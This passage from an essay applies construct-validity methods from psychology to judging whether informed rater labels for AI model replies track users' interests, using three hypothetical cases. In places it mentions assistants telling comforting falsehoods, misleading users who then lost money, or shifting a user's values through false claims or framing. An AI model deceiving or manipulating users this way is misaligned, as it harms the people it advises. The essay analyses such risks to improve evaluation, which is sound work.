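Cronbach and Meehl avoided the regress by checking a test against many measures instead of a single criterion. In their terms, a construct is the quality a test is supposed to measure, and a nomological network is the set of laws connecting that quality to other things. If a test measures the construct, its scores should agree with some measures and not with others. Researchers check the whole pattern and treat each criterion as open to question too.

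They imagine a test that might measure proneness to anxiety. Its scores correlate 0.45 with ratings of tenseness by people who know the test-takers and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. A rival explanation is that the test measures academic ambition, since students who score high also sweat more when told they have failed an exam. But the scores have almost no correlation with vocational aims or social class, which counts against that explanation.

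For informed labels, an obvious rival explanation is that raters are just following the document they received. The two explanations lead to different predictions:

| Test | If labels follow the user's interests | If labels follow the document |
|---|---|---|
| Plant an error that raters could discover by other means | Many raters resist the error | Raters repeat it |
| Add an accurate document that doesn't bear on the user's goal | Labels hardly change | Labels favour answers that repeat it |
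| Give the same question and document to users with different goals | Labels differ with the goal | Labels stay the same |
| Give users the replies that the labels favour | Users do better in several respects | Users do better only where the document is right and relevant |

When a result contradicts a prediction, the result alone doesn't show what went wrong. Cronbach and Meehl list three possibilities: the test doesn't measure the construct, the theory behind the prediction is wrong, or the experiment was a poor test of the prediction. If informed labels fail to predict users' later satisfaction, the labels may be bad, satisfaction may be a poor guide to users' interests, or too few users may have replied. A developer who changes the theory in response has to test the new version on fresh data. Cronbach and Meehl would advise against using the test in practice until the conflict is resolved.

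The method produces a degree of validity instead of a yes or no. Cronbach and Meehl use a test of creativity to show how to put rough limits on that degree. Labels, for example, might have a correlation of 0.4 with answer length, which the developer considers irrelevant to users' interests, and 0.6 with how well users achieve an assigned goal. Squaring the first figure shows that at least 16% of the consistent variation in the labels is irrelevant. Squaring the second suggests that at least 36% is relevant, so the relevant share is between 36% and 84%. The lower limit is tentative because the measure of goal achievement may contain irrelevant variation that the labels share.

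A measure can become more trustworthy than the criterion that first supported it. People originally had reason to trust thermometers because the readings roughly matched what felt hot. The readings then proved more consistent than touch, led to simpler laws and fitted a theory of heat, so people now trust the thermometer when the two disagree. Informed labels might likewise begin by matching users' satisfaction and end up as the better measure, but they would need an equivalent of the theory of heat. Predicting what users do isn't enough, because a measure of how persuasive an assistant is could also predict this well.

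The method also requires researchers to agree on what the construct means. Cronbach and Meehl imagine one researcher who uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault and another who includes repressed hostility. Evidence that convinces the second that a test measures aggressiveness may convince the first that it doesn't. Two people could likewise draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence about a set of labels if one thinks users' interests consist in feeling content and the other thinks they include knowing the truth.

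Alexandrova and Haybron (2016), in *Is Construct Validation Valid?*, accept the logic of this method but object to how well-being researchers practise it. Researchers check whether a questionnaire correlates with things that seem relevant, but nearly everything in the field correlates with nearly everything else. Two measures could therefore both pass even if one suggested that money matters more than relationships and the other suggested the reverse. This has more or less happened with two common kinds of questionnaire. People's evaluations of their lives track material prosperity more closely, while their reports of feelings track things like being treated with respect and having friends they can count on. Statistics alone can't show which measures well-being better.

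They also criticise how researchers chose the words in a popular questionnaire about feelings. The researchers used statistics to shorten a long list of English words for moods. The final questionnaire includes "alert" and "attentive" but leaves out joy and serenity, which probably matter more to most people. A developer could repeat the mistake by building a scale for rating advice from whichever qualities raters score most consistently.

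Another critic, Schimmack, says in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers follow Cronbach and Meehl's recommendation to measure construct validity with a nomological network, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown.

Alexandrova and Haybron propose that researchers also assess what they call normative validity, the extent to which a measure respects what is important about the thing it measures. A developer would explain why its criterion, such as correct answers or later satisfaction, matters to these users, and which theory of well-being that explanation relies on. They admit that philosophers disagree about such questions. Other people could then see which view the labels depend on and reject the labels if they disagree with it, though the explanation wouldn't end the regress.

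### Three cases

The five criteria can conflict even when the developer applies each one correctly. Consider three users:

- A man asks what his late father's medal was for. The assistant says bravery, but in fact the army gave one to every soldier in the unit. He is proud of the medal and never learns the truth.
- A woman asks about a knee operation. The assistant correctly explains that it helps 90% of patients and makes 10% worse. She has the operation and gets worse.
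- The lawyer keeps talking to the assistant about her career. After several weeks she values a free evening at $500 instead of $300, and she turns the partnership down.

| Criterion | The medal | The operation | The partnership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiable answers | Bad, because the answer was false | Good, because the odds were right | Can check facts, but not the value of an evening |
| Assigned goals | Bad if the goal is to learn the truth, good if it is comfort | Good if scored on the odds, bad if scored on the result | Bad by her old priorities, good by her new ones |
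| What happened to users | Good, because he is happier | Bad for her, possibly good on average | Less money, more free time |
| What users say later | Good | Often bad | Probably good, but only her later self answers |
| Independent experts | Historians say bad, grief counsellors may disagree | Good, if they don't know the result | Divided according to their own priorities |

In the medal case, the answer key conflicts with the man's happiness and his own later report. An informed rater would probably mark the answer down. That label is wrong about his interests if well-being consists in pleasant feelings, but it may be right if well-being includes knowing the truth about one's family. Railton's account doesn't automatically favour the truth, because a fully informed version of the man might want his actual self to go on believing the story.

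The developer can ask other users, before they have anything to lose, whether they would want the truth about a relative even if it were disappointing. Their answers are better evidence of what people want than this man's approval, because they don't depend on a false belief about a particular medal, though they could still be wrong about him. The conflict also arises in fewer cases than it seems to, because false beliefs often harm the people who hold them, as they apparently harmed the misled Claude users who lost money or relationships. Training that rewarded comforting falsehoods about medals might well encourage harmful ones too.

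Most of the conflict over the operation disappears once the developer separates the quality of the advice from luck, as with the television that broke. Records of many similar patients can confirm that the assistant's odds were right. Her decision also stands under Bernheim's standard, since she understood the options when she chose. On Railton's account, an advisor who knew everything, including how this operation would turn out, would have told her not to have it, but no assistant could have known the outcome. A rater who has seen the result has the same unfair advantage. The fair comparison is with an advisor who knew everything anyone could have known that day.

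Her attitude to risk is still unknown. By the same calculation as for the travel insurance, she should have the operation only if getting worse would be less than 9 times as bad for her as improving would be good. The answer key contains the probabilities, but only she can make that comparison.

Some people would also reject the rule of multiplying values by probabilities. Infante and colleagues discuss a well-known example in which many people prefer a certain $500,000 to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of $2,500,000 to an 11% chance of $500,000. If u(x) is the value of prize x and winning nothing has a value of 0, the first preference requires 0.11 × u($500,000) to be greater than 0.1 × u($2,500,000), and the second requires it to be smaller. The statistician Leonard Savage had both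 preferences but felt he couldn't keep them because they conflicted with his theory of rational choice. Someone who doesn't accept the theory could keep both, so a developer who treats a very cautious patient as biased is relying on the theory as well as on the medical records.

The lawyer's case is the hardest. Her later satisfaction is weak evidence, because she might have been just as satisfied if she had become a partner and her values had moved the other way. An advisor with full information could agree with either her earlier or her later self, depending on how the advisor acquired it. Under Bernheim's rule, if both of her judgements rest on a correct understanding of the job, neither option is unambiguously better. Someone with an objective account could prefer the free evenings because of her friendships, or the partnership because of the achievement.

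The developer can still find out how the change came about. If the assistant made false claims about life as a partner, someone should correct them and ask her again what an evening is worth. If the figure drops back to $300, the change rested on a factual mistake, and a label that favoured the original advice was right. If it stays at $500, the developer can test whether similar users change in the same direction when the assistant raises the same points in a different order, or when a human adviser raises them. A change that appears only with one order or one adviser is probably due more to the presentation than to the facts. But if her new priorities persist through all these checks, calling either label biased means choosing between her old priorities and her new ones, and the developer should record the case as undetermined.
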